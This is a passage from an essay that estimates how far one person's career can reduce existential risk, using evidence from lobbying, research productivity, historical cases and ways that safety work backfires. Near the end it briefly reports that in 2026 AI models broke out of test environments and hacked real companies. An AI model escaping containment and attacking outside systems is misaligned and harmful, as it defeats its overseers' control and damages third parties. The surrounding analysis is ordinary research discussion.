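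Animal Ask also reviewed 16 studies that estimate how often lobbying succeeds. The 14 observational studies clustered around 50%, perhaps because most disputes have a winner and a loser. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that lobbyists had a 40% success rate in changing policy over four years, according to Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*. The Progressive Policy Institute notes that policy changed on significantly more of those issues after four years than after two, which is encouraging for someone with a 40-year career. But using 40% or 50% in the advocate's estimate would credit the campaign with victories that would have happened without it.

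Estimates of lobbying's effect are usually much smaller. Kang (2015) studied 538 energy policies that came before the US Congress in 2007 and 2008. On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points, partly because supporters and opponents cancelled each other out. A single group with no rivals would have to spend $3 million or more to change the chance by 1.2 points. The money could still be well spent, because the policies were worth more than $400 billion to the major oil companies, which spent $160 million on lobbying.

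If the effect grew in proportion to spending, a 5-point change would cost at least $12.5 million. A campaign with 50 staff at $150,000 each costs $7.5 million a year, so it could produce that change in under two years. A 20-point change would cost at least $50 million, or more than eight $6 million careers. One such career would produce a change of at most 2.4 points, which is worth 120 microdooms if the law reduces existential risk by half a point. That is far better than the original 5, but it requires a very valuable law that nobody lobbies against, and such a law might well pass without help. With Kang's average effect of 0.05 points, the whole campaign would be worth 2.5 microdooms, or 0.05 for each of its 50 staff.

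Lobbying can matter much more on a single large bill. emLab, an environmental research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, estimates that all the lobbying on the Waxman–Markey climate bill lowered its chance of passing by 13 percentage points, because the opponents' lobbying was more effective. It also finds diminishing returns, so the proportional prices above are probably too low for large changes. The 13 points are a net effect, and each side may have moved the odds by more. Still, a person with a 20% chance of deciding a law would have a larger effect than the net effect of all the lobbying on that bill.

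Experiments avoid the problem that lobbyists choose the fights they expect to win. The only study in Animal Ask's review that measured a counterfactual effect was an experiment. An anti-smoking coalition emailed 72 New Hampshire legislators about a bill for smoke-free workplaces and did not email 71 others. When the bill came up for passage, 50% of the first group voted for it, compared with 42% of the second. Eight percentage points is a big effect for some emails, but it comes from one bill in one state.

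Later experiments were less encouraging. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and chose at random which legislators heard from them about which bills. The lobbyists did not increase legislators' public support for their bills in any of the four experiments. In the first, a disabled veteran who campaigned for veterans' causes and a member of the legislature's staff each briefed legislators in person with the same information. Legislators co-sponsored 16.3% of the bills when nobody briefed them, 13.5% after a briefing from the campaigner and 26.7% after one from the staffer. Some of the staffer's advantage came from the mix of bills, and the estimated advantage falls to about 4 percentage points after allowing for that. The other three experiments measured support by tweets, which are very different from votes.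 Even so, the estimate may need to be higher for a policy adviser inside government than for a campaigner outside it.

*Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, a review of research on the US Congress, gives "a very heavily qualified yes" on whether lobbying works and advises against taking any number from the literature. It finds that lobbying works best on issues that get little public attention and that defenders of the status quo usually have the advantage. Some of its case studies describe very large effects. Terry Dawson, an adviser to a House of Representatives committee, apparently persuaded its chair to add a provision to a 1991 law requiring NASA to investigate how to detect and deflect asteroids. Most of the dangerous asteroids are now known and tracked. If that account is right, Dawson may have had far more than a 20% chance of deciding the provision. But asteroids pose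 so little existential risk that deciding an asteroid law can't reduce the total risk by anything near 0.1 percentage points.

The danger from AI is bigger, but most AI laws don't address it. Engine reports that chatbots were the largest category in 2026, with close to 100 bills and at least a dozen new laws. The Illinois law is more relevant, and OpenAI endorsed it after opposing similar bills. A campaigner who worked on it could reasonably wonder whether it passed because of the campaign, because OpenAI changed its position, or because the campaign changed OpenAI's position.

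Given this evidence, 5% is generous for an ordinary campaign on a contested bill but believable for a well-run campaign on a bill that few people oppose. The assumption that the law would reduce existential risk by half a percentage point is more speculative. If the law reduced it by 0.05 points instead, the advocate's 5 microdooms would become half a microdoom.

### An estimate for everyone at once

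A similar calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum estimates the effect of a whole effort rather than one person's share. The writer, an editor of AI safety research who was deciding where to donate, started from a 6% chance that AI destroys the world. He or she then assumed that some intervention could remove 10% of that risk, and that people have a 10% chance of identifying it and a 10% chance of then carrying it out successfully. Multiplying these gives 0.06 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 60 microdooms. The writer concluded that the effort would beat giving to the Against Malaria Foundation only if it cost less than $1.92 billion. Divided among 3,000 people, the estimate comes to 0.02 microdooms each.

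The writer thought these 10% chances were too optimistic, because the solution has to work technically and also be accepted by governments and companies that profit from faster AI. An earlier version assumed that the intervention would remove only 1% of the risk. A reader objected that this combined two odd beliefs, a 94% chance that there is no problem and near certainty that nothing can be done if there is one. The reader asked why there couldn't be a problem that 1,000 researchers could solve in ten years, and put the chance of averting a catastrophe that would otherwise happen nearer to one in ten. With a 6% risk, that is 0.6 percentage points for the whole effort, or 2 microdooms for each of 3,000 people, which is a hundred times the writer's figure.

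Anyone who thinks AI risk is either trivial or hopeless should have a reason beyond multiplying small numbers. Another commenter noticed that the writer had used commercial pressure and the lack of a second chance twice, first as reasons why a solution would be hard to find and again as reasons why it would be hard to carry out.

### How more steps can produce almost any answer

The reader also complained more generally that people can get nearly any result by splitting a claim into parts and giving each part a reasonable-sounding probability. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The standard example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles that Donald Trump had to clear to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Six hurdles at even odds leave a chance of under 2%, but Trump won. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that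 prediction markets in late March of that year gave him about 75%, which requires something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. A careful forecaster might have thought both numbers were overconfident, but anyone who refuses to use numbers that high can make any event look improbable by adding steps.

The researcher's 10% chance of a sound approach can be broken down in the same way. Suppose the approach is sound only if it passes five tests in turn. At 50% for each test, the chance of passing all five is 3%, and the researcher's 4 microdooms fall to about 1.3. At 80% each, the chance is 33%, and the estimate rises to 13 microdooms. Few people could say with any confidence whether the chance of passing a given test is 50% or 80%.

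The most important safeguard is to make each probability conditional on the earlier steps having gone well. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky, who lists failing to do this as the first problem with such estimates. Here, developers are much more likely to adopt a technique that works than an average proposal, so the 20% should be the chance that they adopt a working technique. If the true figure is 60%, the estimate triples to 12 microdooms. The figures for other steps may then need to be lowered. Other people are more likely to find an approach if it is sound, and developers who readily adopt safety techniques may already be careful enough that this one reduces risk by less than two percentage points.

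Listing alternatives can cause the opposite error. A fair estimate should include the other ways a researcher might help if their technique fails, such as training a brilliant student, warning a company about a flaw or giving someone else the right idea. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that a long list of ways for something to happen can make it look too likely. If a researcher has ten independent ways to succeed, each with a true chance of 0.1%, the chance that at least one works is about 1%. Someone who rounds each chance up to 1%, because 0.1% seems too low, will get nearly 10%.

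A factual mistake in one input distorts the result just as much, because the inputs are multiplied together. The calculator in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* used a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group pointed out that its estimate had been 25%. Correcting the figure would multiply the estimated risk reduction by about 33.

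Another useful check is to multiply several steps together and ask whether the result looks right. The researcher's first three steps multiply to 0.2%, so one project in 500 produces a sound technique that developers adopt and that nobody else would have found in time. A field of 3,000 people in teams of ten has 300 projects. At that rate, they would on average produce 0.6 such techniques and lower existential risk by 1.2 percentage points. Someone who expects the field to produce five such techniques should raise the researcher's estimate from 4 microdooms to 33.

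## How far above the average can one person be?

An estimate of 0.1 percentage points could be much too high for most people and still be right for a few. If a field of 3,000 people reduces risk by 10 percentage points in total, those few would have to be 30 times as effective as the average member. Incomes, book sales and company valuations often differ by far more than that. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large values account for much of the total. *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, 2026) describes heavy-tailed success as common in competition and studies it among fighter pilots, Olympic athletes and American academics applying for research grants.

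### A field where a tenth of the people do nine-tenths of the good

Jurkovic's post on microdooms has a third model besides the logarithmic and linear ones. It gives AI safety researchers a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed curve in which the share of people whose effect exceeds *x* is

P(effect > x) = (m / x)^α.

Here *m* is the smallest effect anyone has, and α, the tail index, measures how equally effects are spread across people. When α is lower, the people at the top account for more of the total effect.

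Jurkovic assumes that 350 people have together reduced risk by 10 percentage points, and that 10% of them account for 90% of the reduction. The mean is then 286 microdooms per person, but the median is only 31. The 90th percentile is 269, so more than nine in ten people are below the mean.

The post doesn't say how many people are above 1,000 microdooms (0.1 percentage points), but we can work it out from the percentiles. They fit a Pareto distribution with a minimum effect of about 12 microdooms and a tail index of about 0.74. The share of people above 1,000 microdooms is therefore (12/1,000)^0.74, or just under 4%, which is about 13 of the 350 people.

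A Pareto distribution with an index below 1 has no finite mean. However many people one samples, the next extreme value is likely to be large enough to raise the average again. Jurkovic gets a mean of 286 only by fixing the total at 10 percentage points and dividing it among 350 people. Spacing those people evenly along the curve gives the top person about 3.2 percentage points, nearly a third of the field's total, and gives the top 13 about three-quarters. If it is hard to believe that one researcher has already reduced existential risk by three percentage points, the estimates for the other twelve are equally doubtful.

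The count also depends on how much the whole field has achieved. The table uses Jurkovic's curve with different values for the total effect and the number of people.

| Field's total effect (points) | People | Mean (microdooms) | Median (microdooms) | People above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 350 | 286 | 31 | 13 |
| 2 | 350 | 57 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 350 | 29 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 33 | 1.6 | 13 |
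| 2 | 3,000 | 6.7 | 0.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 2 |

Growth from 350 people to 3,000 hardly changes the number at the top, because on so steep a curve the newcomers take very little from the leaders. It does change a random member's chance of being one of them, from about 1 in 27 to 1 in 230. (These are shares of the total, not counterfactual effects.)

### How unequal is research really?

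Jurkovic's 90% is an assumption. Nobody can measure how unequally people reduce existential risk, so the best available evidence comes from other kinds of work. Daniel and Todd collected much of it in *How much does performance differ between people?* Among companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 1% account for more than 80% of the total value. Among cooks and others in moderately complex jobs, the top 1% produce only 3.7% of the output. Among scientists with long careers, the top 1% receive about 7% of all citations, which is much closer to the share for cooks than to the share for start-ups.

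The next table shows what several of these distributions would imply for a field of 3,000 people that removes 10 points of risk.

| If effects were as unequal as... | Share of the top 1% | People above 1,000 microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| output in moderately complex jobs | 3.7% | 0 |
| citations over a long scientific career | 7.2% | 0 |
| citations to papers in *Nature*, by scientist | 26% | about 4 |
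| Jurkovic's model | about 80% | 13 |

The *Nature* figures cover only scientists whose papers in the journal were cited more than average, so they describe an elite. Daniel and Todd also warn against trusting any fitted curve far beyond the data, which is where the figure of 1,000 microdooms lies.

In Jurkovic's original field of 350 people, the mean was 286 microdooms, so 1,000 microdooms (0.1 percentage points) was only three or four times the average. The career-citation curve would put about ten people above 1,000 in that field, but nobody in a field of 3,000 with the same total effect. As the field has grown, a claim of 0.1 points has therefore come to rely much more on extreme inequality between individuals.

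Citations may understate how much researchers differ in their effect on existential risk. A safety technique that every developer adopts could reduce the risk more than a thousand well-cited papers that nobody uses, and most papers might have no effect on it. This is a reason to take a curve like Jurkovic's seriously, although it doesn't show which curve is right.

### Can anyone spot them beforehand?

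Lottery winnings are extremely heavy-tailed, but every ticket is worth the same before the draw. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a short summary of the same review, uses this example to distinguish differences in past results from differences that can be predicted. An expected reduction in risk is a forecast, so only predictable differences can raise one person's estimate above another's.

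How predictable the differences between people are depends partly on how their qualities combine to produce results. If intelligence, effort and social skill multiply each other's effects, someone who is moderately better at all three will be much better overall, and an employer who can measure these qualities can predict the difference. People will differ much less if the effects only add up.

The most detailed evidence in the review comes from a 2016 study by Sinatra and colleagues, who followed 2,887 physicists with long careers. They modelled each paper's citations as luck multiplied by an ability factor that is fixed for each scientist. Luck matters more for a single paper, but it averages out over a career, and differences in ability and number of papers explain most of the differences in total citations.

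The ability factor varies fairly little between scientists. A scientist at the 99th percentile for this factor has 2.9 times the median value, and one at the 99th percentile for number of papers has written 3.8 times the median number. Someone at both levels, perhaps one scientist in 10,000, could expect about 11 times the citations of a scientist at the median for both, or roughly eight times the average. If effects on existential risk varied in the same way, this person could expect to reduce it by about 280 microdooms, compared with an average of 33.

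Even that requires knowing the ability factor. Estimating it from a scientist's first 20 papers predicts later success much better than chance, but for about 40% of the most productive scientists, the forecast of one common citation measure was off by more than two standard deviations. The factor also might not reflect ability. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) shows that a model in which scientists copy citations from one another's reference lists could produce the same pattern without any differences in talent.

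Other studies seem to disagree about whether early success lasts. Kwiek and Roszka (2024), in *Are Scientists Changing their Research Productivity Classes*, traced 4,165 Polish associate professors back to their years as assistant professors. Of those now in the top tenth for publications, weighted by the prestige of the journal, 46.5% had been in the top tenth before, and none had come from the bottom tenth. By contrast, *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, reports that forecasts of early-career researchers' future impact from the h-index have almost no reliability. (A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.)

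The two findings are compatible. The Polish study measures how much people publish, which depends largely on lasting habits and circumstances, and it includes only people who reached associate professor. The h-index can never fall, so forecasts of it look accurate partly because old papers still count. The importance of someone's new work is harder to predict, and that is what matters for existential risk.

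In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) combined data on more than 34,000 elite adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions and chess players. The world's ten best chess players under 14 and the ten best adults later on are nearly 90% different people, and the same is true of youth and adult international athletes. Early in their careers, future Nobel laureates had less citation impact than nominees who never won.

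Early success is still a very good sign. In sports with usable data, athletes who reached international junior championships had about 49 times everyone else's odds of reaching senior ones. But most senior champions come from the athletes who did not reach junior championships, because there are so many more of them. A funder who backs only prodigies will therefore miss most of the eventual stars.

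Daniel and Todd cite a study of contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. It found that each additional point was associated with 4.5% more citations later on, so a 20-point gap, out of a possible 42, corresponds to about 2.4 times as many citations. *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that no universally reliable method exists for identifying future stars among AI researchers, and tries to build a better method.

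### When to expect more than the mean

Someone without a record that helps predict their impact should start from the mean rather than the median, as Taylor argued, because the mean includes the small chance of ending up at the top. In Jurkovic's original field, a newcomer who used the median would expect 31 microdooms, just over a tenth of the mean. They would still have to lower the mean to account for diminishing returns, and it applies only to people who get a job in the field, which many applicants don't.

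Moving far above the mean takes strong evidence. With 3,000 people, a total effect of 10 points and Jurkovic's curve, the top 13 average about 5,400 microdooms each, and everybody else averages about 10. To expect 1,000, a newcomer would need a chance of about 18% of joining the 13:

0.18 × 5,400 + 0.82 × 10 ≈ 980.

A random entrant's chance is 0.4%, so the newcomer must be more than 40 times as likely as a typical colleague to reach the top. By coincidence, 18% is also the share of international-level junior athletes who later compete internationally as seniors, according to Güllich and colleagues. So a young researcher would need a record that predicts success about as well as a place on a national junior team does. But junior athletes stand out from everyone who plays the sport, including hobbyists, while the researcher would have to stand out from people who are already professionals.

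This calculation also assumes a generous total effect for the field. If the total is 2 percentage points, the same 13 people average only about 1,100 microdooms each, and a newcomer would have to be almost certain of joining them to have an expected effect of 0.1 percentage points.

One reader of Taylor's table suggested that published research and admission to a leading doctoral programme could be evidence that someone is far above the average. These should raise an estimate, but hundreds of people in the field have them, and they can't all have an 18% chance of being among 13. Stronger evidence would be that other researchers had dropped their own approaches to build on the person's work, or that an AI developer had changed its practice because of it. If someone has done several years of competent work that nobody uses, the estimate should fall below the mean, even if they started out promisingly.

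80,000 Hours suggests that in work where output is heavy-tailed and somewhat predictable, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply a person's expected output several times. Going from the 80th to the 95th percentile multiplies output by about six on Jurkovic's curve, but only doubles it on the curve for career citations. Either increase is a good reason for people to choose work that suits them unusually well, but a person at the 95th percentile in a field of 3,000 still has 150 people above them.

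Daniel and Todd guess that large predictable differences between people are common in complex work whose results can spread widely, a description that fits AI safety research. They call this guess debatable and say their investigation made them slightly less confident in it.

### Petrov, Arkhipov and Nalin

People often cite Stanislav Petrov to show doubters that one person can matter. In September 1983, he was on duty at a Soviet command centre when satellites appeared to detect American missiles, and he correctly judged it a false alarm. In *Can one person make a difference?*, 80,000 Hours says he "likely prevented a nuclear war" and credits him with saving roughly a billion lives.

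Petrov's judgement was brave and correct, but he couldn't launch missiles himself. The computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and he phoned his superiors to insist that it was false. At least three more levels of command would have assessed it before anyone acted. The Soviet Union had also built its nuclear forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so its leaders would probably have waited for explosions. But Petrov may have been hard to replace at his post. According to an account at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, he was still convinced thirty years later that any of his fellow officers would have reported the alarm as a real attack.

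How likely would war have to have been without him for Petrov to have cut existential risk by 0.1 percentage points? On Ord's figures for the coming century, about one full-scale nuclear war in 50 would lead to an existential catastrophe. If the same ratio held in 1983, when arsenals were much larger, the chance of war that night must have been 5 percentage points higher without Petrov:

0.05 × 1/50 = 0.001.

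Given the other safeguards, a 1-point reduction in the chance of nuclear war seems at least as believable as a 5-point reduction, and would equal 200 microdooms, or 0.02 percentage points of existential risk. So the most famous example of one person saving the world may have reduced existential risk by less than 0.1 points, even though lowering the chance of nuclear war by 1 point is an enormous achievement.

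Vasili Arkhipov's case looks closer to a single point of failure. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American forces surrounded the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2022) reconstructed the events from the recollections of the crew and other commanders. The submarine surfaced at night to charge its batteries, and aircraft flew low overhead with searchlights and fired their cannons. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun, so he ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

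Arkhipov's only known public account, from 1997, leaves out the order and his part in stopping it. The fullest version comes from the commander of a different submarine, and none of the B-59 crewmen who later confirmed the order had seen the exchange on the conning tower. If the accounts are right, the officer on the stairs deserves some credit too. A nuclear attack on American ships might well have led to all-out war that day, but this is not certain. If the chance of that was one half, and Arkhipov lowered the chance of a launch by 10 percentage points, he lowered the chance of all-out war by 5 points and, at the same ratio of 1 in 50, existential risk by 0.1 points.

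Both men became famous because of how things turned out. Officers in the same kind of post whose shifts passed quietly did not. Suppose 1,000 officers serve in such posts and one of them, whom nobody could have identified beforehand, faces a moment worth 1,000 microdooms. When they signed up, each officer's expected contribution was one microdoom.

David Nalin, an American physiologist, helped to develop oral rehydration therapy, in which patients with cholera and other diarrhoeal diseases drink a solution of glucose and salt. The treatment has saved over 50 million lives. 80,000 Hours accept that someone else would eventually have discovered it, and guess that Nalin brought it forward by five months. At 1.25 million lives a year, he would have saved about 500,000 lives, or 1% of the total. They warn that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. In *A 15-year search for the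 world's most pressing problem*, Todd also refers to the work of "Nalin and others". If the speed-up was a joint effort, the credit for those 500,000 lives would have to be shared.

Even making a discovery five months sooner might not save more lives. Karl Landsteiner discovered blood groups and so made transfusions safe, but most of the benefit came decades later, when many more people had access to modern medicine. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that an earlier discovery might therefore have made little difference. Finding an AI safety technique five months sooner might also make little difference if developers don't need it for another five years.

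These cases show that one person's effect can be thousands of times larger than the average. They are less useful for showing how anyone could have planned to have such an effect, although, as 80,000 Hours points out, it was foreseeable that someone high up in the Soviet military might have to make very consequential decisions.

### What a powerful position adds

A person's position is easier to observe than their talent. A junior researcher at an AI company can improve one technique, but the head of the company can decide whether to use it, how many people work on safety and whether to delay a dangerous model.

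Suppose one company's conduct accounts for 3 percentage points of existential risk. A leader who cuts that by a thirtieth, compared with whoever would otherwise have had the job, reduces existential risk by 0.1 percentage points. This seems possible for a few people, and they wouldn't need to be geniuses. But a cautious leader who replaces another cautious leader may change almost nothing. One who is far more cautious than the board, the investors and the competition will allow may not keep the job for long.

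The same calculation gives a much lower figure for someone who hopes to reach the top one day. A graduate with a 1% chance of getting that job can claim an expected reduction of 10 microdooms, assuming they would still lead the way they now intend to. Senior officials who control pandemic or nuclear policy have similar advantages, but less existential risk to remove. By Ord's estimates, a minister who eliminated a tenth of the risk from engineered pandemics would cut existential risk by a third of a percentage point, but one who did the same for nuclear war would cut it by only 0.01 percentage points.

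A person can also gain influence by being close to someone in a powerful position. An adviser who changes one major decision by the head of a laboratory may matter more than a researcher with twenty good papers. This influence leaves little trace, so it is unusually easy for the adviser to overestimate.

### Ten years instead of forty

Most of these estimates assume a 40-year career, but many people expect the decisive years for AI to come much sooner. Todd reports that since 2020, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can learn about as wide a range of tasks as people can) has fallen from 50 years away to five. The danger might come some time after AGI arrives, or people might make the important choices before then.

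If the decisive period ends in ten years, a student who needs six years of training has four years of useful work. To reach 0.1 percentage points, they would have to remove 250 microdooms a year, compared with 25 a year over a full 40-year career. Someone already experienced has all ten years and, at the same yearly rate, would do two and a half times as much as the student. If there is a 50% chance that the decisive period ends in ten years and a 50% chance that it lasts the whole career, the student can expect 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 34 = 19 useful years.

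Short timelines are especially bad for late developers. Güllich's future Nobel laureates started more slowly than their rivals, and many might have looked unremarkable after ten years. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) finds that every work in a career is equally likely to be the highest-impact one. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) confirms the pattern for scientists in general, though not for its sample of American-style tenured faculty. If someone finishes only the first quarter of their papers in time, there is a 25% chance that their best one is among them.

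For nuclear war and pandemics, the later decades of a career may matter as much as the first, unless AI changes those risks as well.

AI is also doing a growing share of the research. Todd estimates that fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI, and that AI able to do the work of engineers could in effect expand this workforce more than a hundredfold, to over a million. If safety research also grew a hundredfold, one person's share of the effort would fall from one part in 3,000 to one in 300,000, though someone who directed a hundred AI systems well could keep the old share.

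Whoever decides what the million AI systems work on could have a far larger effect. Assigning just 0.3% of them to safety would add the equivalent of 3,000 researchers, as many as the field has now. If they did as much work as the field has done so far, they would lower a 20% risk by one percentage point, at the earlier rate of 5% per doubling. That is ten times the 0.1-point figure, but it assumes that the AI systems do safety research as well as people and that nobody else would have made the same decision. For a student with a one-in-10,000 chance of holding that job in time, the expected reduction is one microdoom.

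## Could the work raise the risk instead?

Most of the estimates so far count only the catastrophes a career might prevent. But work on existential risk can also help cause a catastrophe, for example if a safety technique lets a company release a dangerous system sooner. A career's expected reduction is the chance that it prevents a catastrophe minus the chance that it causes one.

A career could prevent an existential catastrophe in 50 of a million possible worlds and cause one in another 45. It would then lower existential risk by 5 microdooms rather than 50. If the true harm were a fifth larger than estimated, 54 microdooms instead of 45, the career would raise the risk by 4.

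More influence usually increases both the benefit and the harm. With twenty times the influence, the same person would have 1,000 microdooms of benefit and 900 of harm, for a net benefit of 100. But if the harm were a fifth larger than estimated, they would raise the risk by 80 microdooms. At this ratio of benefit to harm, a net reduction of 0.1 percentage points requires a full percentage point of benefit. Someone who campaigns for better protective masks, with 5 microdooms of benefit and almost no harm, does about as much good as the person with 50 of benefit and 45 of harm, and does it much more reliably.

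People are often unsure whether their work raises or lowers existential risk. One researcher who makes Anthropic's AI models more capable believes that this lowers the risk, but sees around a 25% chance that it is a horrible mistake. At those odds, the work is worth doing only if the harm in the bad case is less than three times the benefit in the good case.

### Helping to start the race

The most serious charge against the AI safety community is that it helped to create the companies it worries about. Sempere counted only benefits when estimating the field's effect, but notes that the rationality community, which has close ties to effective altruism, was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their success then attracted what Sempere calls "amoral mimics", such as Mistral and Inflection AI. Investors who hear warnings that AI could end the world also learn that it could become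 very powerful.

Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy has made a similar point, citing the scientist Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of the movement's concern about AI was the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger thought the movement had given this possibility too little attention, though he didn't say Nielsen was right.

Concern about AI also leads some people to work at these companies. New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October 2026. According to the Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, they knew about the danger when they joined, and some joined because of it, but they later lost trust in the companies.

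It is much harder to say how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive as a result, since others might have founded similar companies anyway. The timing model from *The impact you might have working on AI safety* at least gives a sense of scale. In that model, bringing the lethal AI forward by a day does as much harm as solving alignment a day sooner does good. At a yearly risk of 1%, each day changes the risk by about 27 microdooms. The career with 50 microdooms of benefit and 45 of harm therefore does as much good overall as solving alignment a little over four hours sooner.

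On the same assumptions, if the AI safety community had brought lethal AI forward by about seven weeks, it would have cancelled out the 0.14-point reduction that Sempere credits it with. Seven weeks seems a small acceleration for a community that helped to start three leading AI companies.

Acceleration may also have benefits. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) explains that if AI research slows down while computing power keeps growing, progress could be more sudden later, when systems are closer to being dangerous. A faster pace now might therefore give people more time to study systems similar to the dangerous ones. If an unusually careful company exists, it might also reduce the risk by staying ahead of reckless ones.

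### Safety work that helps to sell the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of safety research with a commercial use. People judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. 80,000 Hours says the technique has helped to control models but arguably also sped up AI development, because a system that does what people want is more useful and attracts more investment. The charity guesses that much alignment research still lowers the risk overall, but says people disagree strongly about which research does.

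Safety research can also reassure people too much. A minister who hears that hundreds of experts are working on alignment may decide that the problem is under control. The experts have some reason not to correct that impression, because they depend on the goodwill of colleagues and possible employers. There is less direct evidence for this harm than for faster development, because getting it would require knowing what governments would have done if they had been more worried.

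The researcher in the earlier step-by-step example lowered the risk by 4 microdooms. If the technique also brought lethal AI forward by four hours, it would add 4.5 microdooms, at 27 a day, and so do slightly more harm than good.

### Dangerous knowledge

In biology, information itself may be dangerous. A scientist who finds out how a virus could spread more easily may help others prepare a vaccine, but may also show an attacker what to make. Nobody can take a publication back, and one careless person is enough to release the information. If ten laboratories make the same discovery and each independently has a 5% chance of publishing it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one does. Scientists also build their careers by publishing, so they are likely to overrate the case for it.

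Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that their $250 billion health programme would remove 1% of the extinction risk from research on dangerous pathogens. If that risk grows in proportion to the amount of such research, a 1% increase in the research would cancel the reduction. A virologist who joins this research to prevent pandemics should therefore be fairly sure that the results will be worth the added risk.

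Publicity can also raise the risk. Berger has described a world in which it is far easier to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one. Suppose a campaign gets 1,000 people to think seriously about human extinction, and 999 of them decide to prevent it while one decides to cause it. If causing it is 1,000 times easier, the campaign has done slightly more harm than good. Berger offered this only as a possibility, but it is a good reason for a biosecurity campaigner to talk about masks and wastewater monitoring, which give an attacker few ideas, instead of the details of the worst pathogens.

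### Would safety work only make the fall worse?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety work may do harm even when it succeeds. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before she fell, so she would die instead of breaking a few bones. A bystander who knew this should refuse to give her the chalk.

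Their argument about AI has four premises:

- *Certain failure.* AI safety will fail at some point. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- *Getting worse.* The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
- *Comparison.* Safety work means that AI will, on average, be more powerful when it first fails.
- *Common decency.* People shouldn't do things that they expect to make the world worse.

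If all four are true, people shouldn't work on AI safety. The argument doesn't apply to safety measures like sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising them doesn't lead to ever more dangerous instruments. They leave open whether the argument applies to nuclear weapons.

An optimist would reject the first premise, arguing that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that each step towards perfection is harder than the last, while causing damage takes no precision. Powerful AI could help make AI safe, but it could also do harm, and even a brief period in which the harm outpaced the help might be enough for a disaster.

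This is a good argument that failure is likely, but it doesn't make failure certain. Suppose that without safety work, a failure is certain and has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. Safety work lowers the chance of any failure to 80%, but AI is more powerful if it does fail. The work reduces existential risk as long as such a failure has less than a 12.5% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. If that chance is 15%, existential risk rises from 10% to 12%.

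The second premise is open to a different objection, that people can limit the damage when AI fails. Cappelen and colleagues reply that harm is harder to undo than to cause, and that such measures may also make the timing of a failure less predictable. Less predictable timing can raise the average damage when damage grows faster and faster. If the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure, a failure after exactly five years does 25 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come after three years or seven, the average wait is still five years, but the average damage is (9 + 49)/2 = 29 units. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument doesn't apply to some measures, such as handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and also give the climber something to grab on the way down.

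Cappelen and colleagues consider a third reply, that they are wrong to focus on the first failure. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first attack fifteen times deadlier, but it is obviously right if the other attacks will happen anyway. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this case is difficult for them, but answer that the later disasters may not be inevitable, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. Safety work might also attract funding and bring the final disaster closer.

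Much of the argument therefore depends on how people would respond to a smaller disaster. The climber's fall ends her climb, but an AI disaster would end AI development only if someone then stopped it. If companies carried on as before, AI would become just as powerful, and the early deaths would have done nothing to prevent a larger disaster. There was a milder test in 2026, in which nobody died. After AI models broke out of test environments and hacked real companies, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). But OpenAI also began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

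The argument applies most strongly to work that fixes small, visible failures and so gives developers the confidence to build more powerful systems. It has little force against work that limits how powerful AI systems become, so it doesn't show that safety work in general is harmful.

### Inside or outside the AI companies?

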